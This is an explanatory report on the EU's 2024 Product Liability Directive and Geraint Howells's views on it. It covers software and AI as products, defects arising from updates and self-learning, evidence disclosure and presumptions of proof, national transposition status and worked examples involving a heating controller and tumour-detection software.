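# Geraint Howells on the EU Product Liability Directive of 2024

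## Who Geraint Howells is and what the 2024 directive replaced

Product liability law decides who pays when a defective product injures someone or damages their property. In the European Union, a single directive from 1985 governed this area for nearly four decades. A directive is an EU law that binds the member states, and each must write its rules into national legislation. The EU has replaced the 1985 directive with *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) of the European Parliament and Council (the 2024 directive). It makes producers liable for defective software, including AI systems, as they already are for defective kettles and cars.

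Geraint Howells, a scholar of consumer law and product liability, is Executive Dean of the College of Business, Public Policy and Law at the University of Galway. He held his first chair at Sheffield, headed the law schools at Lancaster and Manchester, and was dean of law at the City University of Hong Kong. He is a former president of the International Association of Consumer Law and has advised government, the EU and non-governmental organisations. In the subtitle of *Rethinking Product Liability* (2007), he and Duncan Fairgrieve described such a rethinking as the element missing from the European Commission's third review of the 1985 directive. In January 2024 he spoke on "Modernising product liability for the technological age" at the University of Reading's *CCLFR research seminar with Professor Geraint Howells*. Two years later he was listed as a speaker at *Product Liability Reform*,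 a European Law Institute webinar on the Law Commission's review of British product liability law. The Law Commission, the law reform body for England and Wales, had begun the review in September 2025.

Howells's main recent statement on AI is *Developing product liability networks for AI systems in the medical context* (2025), an article written with James Devenney in the Northern Ireland Legal Quarterly. This report relies on the article's abstract for his position on AI, and the abstract gives conclusions without the reasoning behind them. Devenney and Howells prefer strict liability for all products, and they end by calling for either network liability, which a group of connected businesses bears together, or an insurance-based solution.

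### The 1985 directive

The Council adopted Directive 85/374/EEC in July 1985, after the thalidomide disaster had shown how hard it was for people harmed by a medicine to get compensation. Under the ordinary law of negligence, an injured person must show that the manufacturer failed to take reasonable care. Someone scalded by a kettle whose handle snaps off has to find out how the firm designed and tested its kettles, then convince a court that a careful firm would have done better. The 1985 directive removed the need to prove carelessness by introducing strict liability, under which the kettle's producer must pay compensation if the kettle was defective and caused the injury, even if the producer took every precaution.

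A claim has four elements: a product, a defect in it, damage to the claimant of a kind that the directive covers, and a causal link between the defect and the damage. Accounts such as the European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive* list only the last three as matters for the claimant to prove. Nobody disputes that ordinary goods such as kettles are products, but with software, the first dispute was over whether it was a product.

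IADC's *EU Updates on Liability for AI and Software* (2025), a training paper for lawyers, explains that under the 1985 test a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. The test is objective, so courts ask what the public in general may expect, not what the particular claimant expects. They consider how the producer presented the product, what uses one could reasonably expect, and when the product went into circulation. The EU's Court of Justice takes this to be when the product leaves production and enters a marketing process. An injured person has three years to bring a claim, and loses the right altogether ten years after the product went into circulation.

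### The development risk defence

Strict liability in this form always had exceptions. A producer is not liable if it proves, for instance, that the defect arose only after the product had gone into circulation, or that compliance with mandatory rules caused it. The most contested exception is the development risk defence, which frees a producer that proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time could not have revealed the defect. If a medicine damages the liver in a way that no test known at its launch could have detected, the patient may lose even after proving the defect, the damage and the causal link.

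In the recitals to the 2024 directive (the numbered explanations before the articles), the European Parliament and Council tie the defence to the most advanced objective knowledge accessible, not to what the producer actually knew, so a firm that overlooked a published study cannot rely on the defence. The defence still fits poorly with strict liability, because it brings back the question of what a producer could have known and leaves the losses from unforeseeable harm with the person who suffered it. The usual answer is that firms can neither price nor insure a risk that nobody could have discovered, and that without the defence some new products would never reach the market.

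EU lawmakers kept the defence in 2024 but changed the time at which it is assessed. Under Article 11(1)(e), the relevant time is when the product reached the market "or" the period in which it was within the manufacturer's control, which broadly means while the manufacturer can still supply or authorise updates. Recital 52 mentions only the second. If courts follow the recital, a software firm that still updates its program cannot rely on what was discoverable on the day of release, though the "or" in the article leaves it some room to argue that it can. Devenney and Howells take no position on the defence in their abstract, and a preference for strict liability does not imply one, since the 1985 regime was strict and still included the defence.

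### Why software strained the old rules

The lawmakers of 1985 had in mind goods that leave a factory finished, a description that fits software badly. The first difficulty is whether software counts as a "product". According to IADC, the general consensus was that the 1985 directive covered software only when it was part of a tangible product, so a program sold on its own typically fell outside it. On that view, a navigation program built into a car's dashboard was covered, but the same program downloaded to a phone was not.

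A second difficulty was that courts judged a product's safety as of the moment it went into circulation, and the producer had a defence if the defect arose later. That makes sense for a kettle, which the maker never sees again. But a developer may rewrite a program every month, and a system that continues to learn from new data may behave differently a year after its sale. A producer whose own update had introduced a fault could truthfully answer that the fault did not exist when the product went into circulation.

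Connected devices also made it harder to decide where the product ends. A smart fridge may depend on an online service to regulate its temperature, and a navigation system on a continuous supply of traffic data. The device itself may work perfectly even when the data are wrong. The 1985 rules also required the claimant to prove the defect and the causal link, which is hard when the evidence is in code and training data that only the developer holds. In the recitals to the new directive, the European Parliament and Council acknowledged both the uncertainty about what counts as a product and the difficulty of gathering evidence as technical complexity grows. They also pointed to new supply chains, in which goods often come straight from outside the EU through online marketplaces that the old law was not written for.

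### From proposal to application

The European Law Institute, a body of lawyers and scholars, prompted debate with a paper of guiding principles in 2021 and a draft directive in 2022. The Commission published its own proposal on 28 September 2022. The European Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal on 14 December 2023. Parliament approved the text in March 2024, and the Council approved it in October. The two institutions signed it on 23 October, and it appeared in the Official Journal on 18 November. It entered into force on 8 December 2024 and gave member states two years to change their laws.

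As first published, the directive covered products placed on the market or put into service "after 9 December 2026", while the 1985 directive continued to apply to those placed on the market before that date. Read literally, neither covered a product that reached the market on 9 December itself. In May 2026 the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the wording to "after 8 December 2026", so the new rules apply from the 9th. The 1985 rules will still apply to earlier products, so someone injured by a machine that reached the market in November 2026 will sue under them, and can do so until the ten-year limit runs out in 2036.

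### What an injured person can recover

Only natural persons can claim, and only for the kinds of damage in Article 6. The first is death or personal injury, which now expressly includes medically recognised damage to psychological health. According to a recital, such harm must be certified, affect the victim's general state of health and be serious enough that it could require therapy or treatment, so ordinary distress is not enough. During the negotiations, Parliament wanted a court-ordered medical expert to confirm the harm, but the final text does not require this. The ten-year limit becomes twenty-five years for injuries that are slow to emerge.

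The second kind is damage to property other than the defective product itself and anything the owner uses exclusively for professional purposes. Under the old law, claimants bore the first €500 of a property loss. Januschewsky (2026) notes in *Neue Produkthaftung*, a guide for small Austrian software businesses, that this deduction disappears.

The third kind, destroyed or corrupted data, is new. If a faulty update wipes someone's files, they can recover the cost of restoring them, though there may be no loss to compensate if a free back-up exists. Parliament had proposed excluding data losses below €1,000 to prevent large numbers of small claims. The final text has no such threshold, but it excludes all data that the owner uses even partly for professional purposes. This exclusion is stricter than the one for property, with odd results. If a defective heater sets fire to a laptop that a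 freelance designer uses for both work and family photographs, the designer can claim for the laptop and the photographs, but not for the client files.

A person who suffers one of these kinds of damage can be compensated for the material losses that follow from it, such as medical expenses and lost income, and for pain and suffering as far as national law allows. Pure economic loss (money lost without any injury or damage to property or data), invasion of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves create liability. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of software agents that act on a customer's behalf. A company that sells such an agent under its own brand is liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it only loses the customer's money.

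These exclusions mean that other branches of law must deal with much of the harm AI can cause. Devenney and Howells observe that many of the risks of AI in medicine concern data privacy, and a patient whose records leak will have to rely on data protection law. They do not say in their abstract whether product liability should cover such harm.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Commission had intended the 2024 directive to work alongside a second proposed law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have harmonised some national rules on fault-based claims for harm involving AI systems. For example, a hospital that uses a diagnostic program is not the program's manufacturer, so a patient harmed by careless use of it has a claim in negligence or contract, but not under the 2024 directive.

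According to IADC, the Commission announced on 11 February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. It promised to consider whether to make another proposal or choose a different approach. Each country's own law therefore still governs fault-based claims over AI.

The subject came up again in the autumn of 2026, after a series of incidents involving AI agents. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal had left and the case for a new law. A week later, in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that EU lawmakers were divided over bringing back AI liability rules.

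### National laws on the eve of the deadline

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to pass their own legislation, and many were late. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey of all 27 countries by the law firm Reed Smith from about August, found that three had finished. Germany has since finished too. According to Januschewsky, the Bundestag voted on 8 October and the law was published on 27 October, and Nicolas (2026) confirms in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that it applies from 9 December. Austria published a draft in October and closed its consultation on 12 November, but by 4 December the government had not put a bill before parliament. The table shows Reed Smith's findings, updated for Germany and Austria.

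| Stage | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law passed | Hungary (December 2025), Lithuania (June 2026), Croatia (July 2026), Germany (October 2026) |
| Draft law prepared | Austria, Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps only | Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

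The Netherlands and Slovakia were on course to adopt their laws in the autumn, so either may have made progress since August. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person cannot rely directly on the directive against a manufacturer, because it binds states, not businesses. Until the new law takes effect, the claim rests on the old national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as the national law's wording permits.

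CMS's *Transposition Time* notes that Northern Ireland must implement the directive by the same date, even though it is outside the EU. The rest of the United Kingdom can set its own rules, and the Law Commission has since published proposals to extend British product liability law to AI and other digital technologies.

Even where states are on time, their laws will differ somewhat. Article 3 forbids states to be stricter or more lenient than the directive except where it gives them a choice, as it does with the development risk defence. Under Article 18, a state may keep an existing rule that denies producers the defence if it notifies the Commission by 9 December 2026. It may introduce a new rule of that kind only for specific categories of products, on public interest grounds, and after a waiting period of up to six months in which the Commission can give an opinion.

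Most states whose plans are known have kept the defence. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, count nine such states, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. Hungary restricts the defence for medicines that patients take as instructed, and Germany restricts it for genetically engineered products. Finland has long refused to allow the defence at all, and its draft continues to do so. A Finnish court could therefore hold a software company liable for a defect that nobody could have discovered, while a Swedish court would dismiss the same claim.

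## Software and AI as products, and when they are defective

Whichever national law applies, a claim must involve a product. Article 4 of the 2024 directive, in the version sent for signature (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, *Liability for defective products*, 2024), covers all movable items and expressly includes electricity, raw materials, digital manufacturing files and software. Under the 1985 directive, some lawyers argued that a program counted as a product if it came on a disk, because a disk is tangible. In *Next Generation EU Product Liability* (2024), Gerhard Wagner, a professor of private law at Humboldt University in Berlin, writes that this argument was never convincing. The argument became useless once people downloaded their programs.

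### What counts as software

The directive does not define software, but recital 13 lists operating systems, firmware, computer programs, applications and AI systems. Software is a product however it reaches the user, whether it is installed on a laptop or runs on its developer's servers, and the developer counts as its manufacturer.

Services as such fall outside the directive, and software used over the internet can look like either a product or a service. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) proposes to distinguish them by asking who is really using the software, based on who chose it for the task, who decides when to run it and what to feed into it, and who first checks the result. When a hospital runs a cancer-detection system that misclassifies a patient's tissue, the system is a product and its developer can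 be liable under the directive, but the hospital is providing a service. When someone photographs a mole with a phone app and gets a false all-clear, that person is the user, so the app is a product. The institute treats companion chatbots like the app, though it offers the test only tentatively until the EU's Court of Justice rules.

A social media feed is harder to classify, because the company runs the software that selects the posts. The European Law Institute argues that even if the feed is a service, the selection software may be a product that the company made for its own use. The Institute relies on a 2001 judgment about a defective liquid that one hospital had made and another, under the same municipality, used to treat a patient. The Court applied the 1985 directive although nobody had sold the liquid. The Court would again have to decide whether that reasoning works for software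 so closely tied to a service.

The directive covers some digital services, called "related services", as components of a product. These are services without which the product could not perform one of its functions, such as the online service that regulates a smart fridge. If the service makes the fridge unsafe, the service provider and the fridge's manufacturer can both be liable, provided that the manufacturer supplied the service or agreed to the connection. Recommending a brand or leaving a connection technically possible does not count as agreement. Internet access is not a related service, but a device that becomes dangerous if it loses its connection may be defective.

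### Design files, hobbyists and open-source software

A digital manufacturing file contains the instructions that a 3D printer or machine tool follows to make an object. If a firm sells a faulty design for a bicycle part and the printed part snaps, the firm can be liable for the rider's injuries. Howells argued for this kind of liability before the reform. In *Protecting the Values of Consumer Law in the Digital Economy*, a chapter from about 2018, he, Twigg-Flesner and Willett proposed extending producers' liability to digital content. They started from what they call the need ethic, which puts the protection of vulnerable consumers ahead of business self-interest and consumer self-reliance. They reasoned that consumers of 3D-printed goods face risks at least as high as before and are no less vulnerable, and that there is too little evidence that strong protection holds back innovation.

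3D printing also turns hobbyists into producers, but strict liability traditionally applies only to businesses. Howells and colleagues asked whether this would leave injured people with nobody to sue, and whether other businesses in the supply network should then be liable. In *Protecting Consumer Protection Values in the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, Howells (2019) later wrote that the position of hobbyists and the status of software had needed attention even before the digital revolution.

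The 2024 directive treats software as a product but exempts hobbyists. Design files count only if someone develops or supplies them commercially, and Article 2 excludes free and open-source software (software whose code anyone may use, change and share) developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Supply becomes commercial when the developer charges a price, or takes personal data in return and uses them for more than improving the software's security or compatibility. A manufacturer that builds free code into a commercial product is liable for defects in that code, but the volunteer who wrote it is not. Wagner describes the exemption as a privilege for a group of people rather than for a type of software. He doubts that it was necessary, since the directive covers only commercial supply.

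### Information and AI-generated advice

Recital 13 also excludes information from the products covered, so liability does not extend to the content of media files or e-books, or to "the mere source code of software". The last phrase is puzzling, because all software runs on source code. Wagner would limit the exclusion to what the Commission's proposal called "pure information". The exclusion goes back to the *Krone* judgment of 2021, in which the Court of Justice refused to apply product liability to a newspaper that had printed harmful health advice. Wagner would also exclude an e-book containing the same advice and a phone app that gives wrong advice about edible mushrooms.

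That last example could cover two kinds of app. An app that reproduces a printed field guide is effectively a book. If the app instead identifies mushrooms from the user's photographs, the software produces the fatal answer and no author wrote it. Wagner does not distinguish between the two, and the American cases he cites are claims involving publishers, so they are relevant only to the first kind.

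The European Law Institute does separate them. It imagines a social media user with a skin disease who finds a post recommending a horseradish poultice as a home remedy. The post says to apply it for eight hours, but the person posting meant eight minutes. The exclusion applies if the platform's AI merely displays the post, but not if the AI composes the recipe from various sources and makes the same mistake. By that reasoning, the photograph app is a product whose maker can be liable. Twigg-Flesner is one of the institute's authors but Howells is not, so this is not evidence of Howells's own view.

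Clemens Danda, a legal researcher, goes further in the opening chapter of Ebers, Gsell and colleagues' *Neue europäische Produkthaftung* (2025). He argues that the exclusion was meant for content that people create for other people, who remain in control of what they do with it. The directive already departs from the exclusion for design files, which recital 16 describes as containing "functional information", and Danda would apply the same idea to data that machines use. He also finds it odd to separate a harmful output from the defective software that produced it. If AI output counted as mere information, responsibility would shift to the doctor or lawyer who relied on it, although people who trust such systems often stop checking them.

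Howells proposes three questions: whether the use of the output is purely technical, whether software generated it without human contribution, and whether a person has any real influence over how it is used. A robot that acts on a language model's plan is an easy case for liability. The mushroom app is a harder case because software alone generates the answer, but a person reads it and decides whether to eat the mushroom. His broader argument still favours liability for the app, since the mistake comes from a defect in the software.

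The European Law Institute's distinction between displaying and generating is simpler to apply, though a chatbot that rewords a web page does both to some extent. Courts could adopt either approach, because the exclusion is only in the recitals and Article 4 includes software without qualification. The need ethic would also favour a narrow exclusion, but that is an inference from Howells's general position. Danda (2025) still describes the exclusion as a major challenge that the directive does not address, in the abstract of a Hong Kong talk titled *Generative AI under the New EU Product Liability Directive*.

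### The defect test

Article 7 keeps the 1985 test, which asks what safety the public is entitled to expect, and adds that a product is defective if it lacks the safety that EU or national law requires. A firm cannot lower the public's expectations by listing every conceivable danger in a manual. It must also allow for predictable misuse, such as a lapse of concentration or the behaviour of children.

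Courts take all the circumstances into account, and several of those that Article 7 lists matter especially for AI:

- **Learning.** Courts consider how any ability to keep learning after sale affects the product. According to recital 32, a firm that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.
- **Other products.** A smart lock must be safe alongside the devices that its maker can expect people to connect to it.
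- **Safety and cybersecurity rules.** A security hole can make a product defective, and the manufacturer's liability does not shrink because a criminal exploited it.
- **Timing.** Courts look at the moment when the product reached the market or, if the manufacturer kept control of it, the moment when that control ended.

A better version does not by itself prove that the earlier one was defective. Otherwise every improvement would be an admission of liability.

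Wagner doubts that the reference to legal requirements changes much. He points out that a diesel car that breaks emissions rules is not defective for the purposes of a traffic accident, because those rules do not protect against collisions. His conclusion about the car is sound, but he supports it with a sentence in recital 34 that concerns recalls and similar interventions rather than breaches of safety law. However, where a product breaks a mandatory safety rule designed to prevent the harm that occurred, courts presume a defect under Article 10.

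His main criticism is of the claim that this liability is strict. He argues that it is strict for manufacturing defects, where one unit departs from the maker's own specifications. If one bottle in a million explodes, a court doesn't need to ask whether the factory was careful. But a design defect affects every unit, so a court needs a standard for how safe the design should have been. Wagner thinks the only workable standard is to compare the cost of a safer design with the harm it would prevent, which is also how courts judge negligence. Germany's highest civil court takes this approach to design defects, but the French Cour de cassation has refused to weigh the risks of medicines against their benefits.

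The point matters for AI because copies of a program are normally identical, so most software faults are design faults. Someone injured by a delivery robot that failed to detect a kerb may have to argue that a better sensor or more testing would have been worth the money. Wagner also reads the directive as limiting liability to reasonably foreseeable harm. For systems that learn, Recital 32 is hard to reconcile with this reading, since it makes the firm answerable for behaviour that nobody expected. But Article 7 lists the ability to learn as only one of many circumstances to consider, so courts could still adopt Wagner's reading.

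### Updates and the manufacturer's control

Article 11 keeps the defence that the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market, but Article 11(2) removes it where the defect results from any of the following, as long as the cause was within the manufacturer's control:

- a related service;
- software, including updates and upgrades;
- a lack of the updates needed to keep the product safe;
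- a substantial modification.

A manufacturer has control when it supplies a component or change itself, or consents to someone else doing so. It also has control for as long as it is able to supply updates. Because the definition depends on ability rather than willingness, a firm that announces the end of support but could still send out a repair has arguably kept control. Wagner sees one principle behind these rules, that liability follows control over the risk. The European Law Institute applies the same reasoning to self-learning. When a system becomes defective by learning, the cause is typically its design, which is the manufacturer's responsibility.

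Under Recital 51, the directive does not oblige anyone to provide updates, yet a manufacturer can be liable for injuries caused by a missing one. Wagner finds the recital a mystery and regards the liability rule as an implied duty to update. The recital and the rule are consistent if the duty is only to compensate. An owner must rely on contract law to demand a security update, but can claim damages under the directive if a burglar exploits the unpatched flaw to disable a smoke alarm and someone is hurt in a fire. An owner who carelessly ignores an available update may receive less or nothing.

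### Substantial modification and self-learning

The law treats a substantially modified product as a new product. Article 4(18) uses the threshold in product safety law where there is one. Otherwise, a modification is substantial only if it both changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk. Recital 39 presents similar conditions as alternatives, which would catch many more changes. The article should prevail, since a recital can explain a rule but not replace it.

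A business that makes such a change without the original manufacturer's consent, and then puts the product back on the market, becomes its manufacturer. It can avoid liability by proving that the defect lay in a part the change did not affect. Wagner would count any change that affects the safety of some part as substantial, which is hard to reconcile with the two conditions. He sees no good reason to make refurbishers liable for defects they did not cause, and notes that the European Law Institute took the opposite view in its comments on the Commission's proposal.

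A substantial modification also starts a new ten-year expiry period, but ordinary updates do not, so a firm can patch its product every month without extending its liability.

Under Recital 40, an AI system can modify itself substantially through continuous learning, without anyone issuing an update. The same two conditions apply. A vacuum robot that learns the layout of a flat is doing what its maker foresaw. If it learned to climb onto furniture, which no risk assessment had covered, and began to fall on people, that could be a substantial modification. The main consequence would be the new expiry period, because the manufacturer is already responsible for learning software under its control. It may be difficult to determine when that period starts, because the recital refers to the time when the modification is actually made, and a system that changes a little every day may have no such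 moment.

### A heating controller that overheats

Suppose a company places a heating controller on the market on 1 March 2027, and it is safe when a family buys it. Over two winters its software learns when the family is at home and how quickly each room warms up. On 10 October 2028 the company releases an update that lets the controller act more freely on what it has learned. In January 2029 the controller runs the boiler for far too long, and the overheated system starts a fire that burns a family member and destroys a sofa.

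The 2024 directive applies because the heating controller reached the market after the changeover in December 2026, and it covers both the burns and the damage to the sofa. The controller is defective because the public does not expect a heating controller to start fires. The company can prove that the controller was safe in March 2027, but that is not a defence here because the company's own update caused the defect. Nor would it be a defence if learning alone had caused the overheating, because the company also controls the learning software. The company may still have the development risk defence, if national law allows it.

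The expiry period for the original controller ends on 1 March 2037. The October update would probably be a substantial modification if it had also let the controller run a hot-water tank, a use the original risk assessment did not cover, and so created a risk of scalding. The family could then sue until 10 October 2038, subject to the ordinary three-year limit.

If a local heating firm made the change by installing its own software with the manufacturer's authorisation, the manufacturer remains liable, and the heating firm is also liable as the maker of a defective component. If the firm instead bought used controllers, altered them substantially without permission and resold them, it becomes their manufacturer. The original company can then rely on the defence that the defect arose later, because it neither supplied nor approved the software.

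The firm's liability is less clear if it altered the family's own controller without permission, because it may not have put the device back on the market. The family can avoid this problem by treating the new software as the defective product and the firm as its manufacturer. If the family had downloaded the same software from a hobbyist who gave it away, the directive would give them no claim against the hobbyist and probably none against the original company.

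### Why digital form should not lower protection

Writing in 2019 about connected products, such as a central-heating thermostat controlled by a phone app, Howells argued that technology does not change what consumers need, including goods that are as safe as they can reasonably expect. He opposed any blanket exemption from consumer law for the sake of innovation, noting that innovative industries had prospered despite product liability, and would reduce protection only for clear gains in consumer welfare. He thought existing law could deal with AI once lawmakers or courts had clarified some of its concepts. The 2024 directive has the same aim, since under recital 3 claimants are to have equal protection whatever the technology, but EU lawmakers replaced the old directive altogether.

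Wagner supports including software for a different reason. When self-driving cars turn drivers into passengers, manufacturers take over the decisions that determine safety, and they will weigh those decisions properly only if they bear the full cost of accidents. He considers consumer protection a poor basis for product liability and would protect business property as well.

The two approaches lead to different results when the person who caused the defect is a hobbyist or cannot be found. Howells and colleagues would depart from traditional doctrine if consumers' needs required it, and hold businesses such as internet platforms liable even though they produced nothing. Wagner opposes full liability for a platform that openly acts as a broker, because he doubts that a business that never handles the goods is best placed to prevent the harm.

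## Disclosure of evidence and presumptions that ease proof

Even when software counts as a product, the injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Article 10(1) of the 2024 directive keeps this rule from the 1985 directive, and national law sets the standard of proof.

A program trained on millions of examples is much harder to examine than a snapped kettle handle. Its answers depend on numerical settings that no programmer wrote, and even an expert who can read them all may be unable to explain a particular answer. The injured person usually cannot see these settings, because only the developer has them. *AI Arriving?*, an article by the British law firm Capsticks, warns that disputes over medical AI will probably need many medical and non-medical experts, which makes proof difficult and costly for both sides.

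In recital 42, the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union (2024) acknowledge that this imbalance can undermine a fair division of risk. They left the burden of proof with claimants but eased it by giving them access to the defendant's evidence and by introducing a set of presumptions.

### Disclosure

Under Article 9, a claimant who has gone to court can ask it to order the defendant to disclose evidence. The claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. This standard has to be lower than proof, since disclosure is meant to provide evidence that the claimant lacks. Merely asserting that a health app caused harm would not be enough, but medical records and a screenshot of the app's advice might be.

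The defendant must then hand over the relevant evidence at its disposal, which for an AI system could include logs, error reports, test results and descriptions of the training data. It may also have to create new documents by compiling or sorting what it has. The court can require the evidence to be presented in a form that is easy to understand if the cost and effort are proportionate, so a developer that hands over a million unlabelled log entries might not meet its obligation.

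Felwick and Knight, in *New EU Product Liability Directive*, describe the disclosure rule as a significant extension of defendants' duties in most EU countries, where civil courts order far less disclosure than common law courts do. Defendants have a matching right if they can show they need the claimant's evidence to counter the claim. The maker of a smart lock, for example, might ask for data from the other devices in the claimant's home. Felwick and Knight expect disclosure to be much less onerous for claimants, because injured people rarely hold many relevant documents.

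Courts must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, which rules out general searches through a company's files. A trade secret does not block disclosure, but the court can restrict who sees the documents, limit attendance at hearings or allow only redacted copies. Protection for legal advice depends on national law. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *The New EU Product Liability Reform* (2026), communications with in-house lawyers remain largely unprotected in Germany and Italy, while France has recently extended protection to them. The firm expects some claimants to consider these differences when choosing where to sue.

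Article 9 has two gaps that matter for AI. It does not regulate disclosure by third parties, so a patient who sues only the developer must rely on national law to get a hospital's records. It also covers only evidence that the defendant has. If the developer is outside the EU and the patient sues the importer instead, the importer may never have seen the training data.

### The five presumptions

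A rebuttable presumption is a fact that the court takes as proved unless the defendant disproves it. Article 10 contains five. Three concern the defect, one concerns the causal link, and the last can cover either or both. The claimant must always prove the damage. The directive does not specify how strong the defendant's evidence must be to rebut a presumption, so this presumably depends on national law.

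If a defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as Article 9 requires, the court presumes that the product was defective. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the product was as safe as the public is entitled to expect, though that is difficult without the documents it withheld. Cleary Gottlieb point out that the directive does not define a failure to disclose. An outright refusal clearly counts, but national courts will have to decide whether late or partial disclosure does, and how to treat logs that a company deleted before anyone sued. The directive contains no equivalent presumption against a claimant who refuses to disclose evidence.

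The court also presumes a defect if the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. If the paint on a toy contains more lead than the law allows, the presumption covers a child's lead poisoning but not a child's choking on a loose wheel. Recital 46 applies the presumption to products that lack a legally required means of recording their own operation, so leaving out the logs does not help a developer. The manufacturer can still prove that the product was safe enough despite the breach.

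Felwick and Knight read Article 7 as making any product that breaks safety law defective, which would leave manufacturers nothing to rebut. Article 7 fits better with the presumption of defectiveness if it covers products that actually lack the required safety, and the presumption covers breaches, such as missing logs, that do not by themselves show that a product was dangerous.

The third ground for presuming a defect is that the claimant shows that the damage was caused by an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances. The recital's example is an exploding glass bottle. A robot mower that drives through a closed patio door would probably qualify too, though the manufacturer might rebut the presumption by proving that someone had tampered with it. AI errors are often less obvious, because a wrong answer can look just like a right one.

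The fourth presumption is that the defect caused the damage. It applies once the claimant has established a defect and the damage is of a kind that typically results from it. Courts are to judge what is typical mainly from similar cases, and there may be few for a new technology. The defendant can rebut the presumption by proving that something else caused the damage.

The fifth presumption matters most for opaque software. A court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but, despite disclosure, faces excessive difficulties in proving them. The difficulties may come from technical or scientific complexity, and recital 48 mentions machine learning. Claimants must argue that the difficulties exist but need not prove them or explain how the AI system works. The defendant can dispute the difficulty or the likelihood, or accept both and prove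 that the product was safe or did not cause the harm.

### Breaches of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes its most detailed safety duties on AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Rimkutė (2026), in *The Regulatory Function of the New Product Liability Directive*, gives the example of Article 10 of that Act, which sets requirements for the data used to train such systems. A breach of these requirements could support a finding that the system is defective. She argues that liability claims help enforce safety law, and that courts should not interpret the directive so that safety duties become "paper rules".

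A breach would help an injured person only if the duty breached guards against the kind of harm they suffered. For example, unsuitable training data can cause a program to miss tumours, so a duty to use suitable data would count, but a purely administrative duty would not. Cleary Gottlieb also list the Digital Markets Act among the laws to consider, but that is mainly a competition law, and few of its rules are meant to prevent injuries.

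The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. The second date matters more for physical injuries because it applies to medical devices. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that software for diagnostic imaging usually counts as high-risk because an outside body must assess it before sale.

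For almost twenty months, then, the 2024 directive will cover new scan-reading programs that do not yet have to meet these duties. Programs already on the market in August 2028 will remain exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Commission may also limit duties that duplicate equally protective rules in other safety laws. But a breach of the medical device rules, which already apply, can trigger the same presumption.

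### A missed tumour

Suppose a company places scan-reading software on the market in September 2028. In March 2029 the software marks a woman's chest scan as clear, and the hospital's radiologist agrees. In December another hospital finds that she has advanced lung cancer. She sues the company and presents both scans, the software's report and an expert's opinion that the tumour was visible on the March scan. This evidence is probably enough to make her claim plausible.

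In the first version of the case, the company discloses everything. Its records show that it trained the program almost entirely on images from newer scanners than the hospital's, and that the program misses twice as many tumours on images from older scanners. The company still sold it for use with both. The patient can argue directly that the program was less safe than the public may expect, or show that the choice of data broke the AI Act and rely on the presumption. If the court finds a defect, it can presume the causal link, since late treatment is a typical result of missed tumours. She must still prove that the delay in treatment made her cancer worse, at least as part of proving her damage. The company can answer that the tumour was already incurable in March.

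Full disclosure could also defeat her claim. No scan reader finds every tumour, and the records might show that this one performs as well as anyone could reasonably expect.

In the second version, the company refuses to disclose its records. The court presumes a defect, but the patient still has to prove the damage and the causal link. It is unclear whether she can also rely on the presumption about typical damage, which applies only when a defect "has been established". An unrebutted presumption arguably establishes one, but the court does not know what the defect is, so it cannot easily say what harm is typical of it. It could infer from her claim that the defect was a tendency to miss visible tumours. The presumption for excessive difficulty is also hard to apply, because it applies "despite the disclosure of evidence" and the company has disclosed nothing. Yet it would be strange if a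 company could avoid that presumption by refusing disclosure.

In the third version, the company hands over all its records and explains them as well as it can, but no expert can tell why the program cleared the scan. The patient argues that proof is excessively difficult. She must then show that a defect is likely, perhaps with evidence that several radiologists spotted the tumour immediately and that the program has missed similar tumours in other patients. To have the causal link presumed as well, she must show that the defect is a likely cause of her injury, for instance with a cancer specialist's evidence that treatment in March would probably have helped. She must also prove the damage.

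The company may reply that experts could test the program without understanding its inner workings, by running the same version on thousands of scans with known results and counting its mistakes. If such a test is practical and affordable, the court might find that proving a defect is not excessively difficult. The test would help less with proving the causal link, which depends on what the doctors would have done with a correct result and how the disease would then have progressed.

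### Whether the presumptions reverse the burden

Jones Day's *Reversal of Burden of Proof* (2023) called the rules on proof the most disputed part of the proposed directive. Parliament wanted claimants to show only that a defect or causal link was "possible", but the final text requires them to show that it is "likely". AmCham EU, the American business lobby in Brussels, called a potential reversal of the burden a "radical and unwarranted change to a fundamental principle of EU law" in its *Statement on the Product Liability Directive* (2023).

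Some lawyers for businesses think the final text comes close to that. Felwick and Knight write that the burden is reversed once the fifth presumption applies. They consider the threshold relatively low, at least for medical, scientific and technical products, so defendants will often have to start by rebutting a presumption. The law firm Freshfields says the changes strongly favour claimants and increase manufacturers' liability risks.

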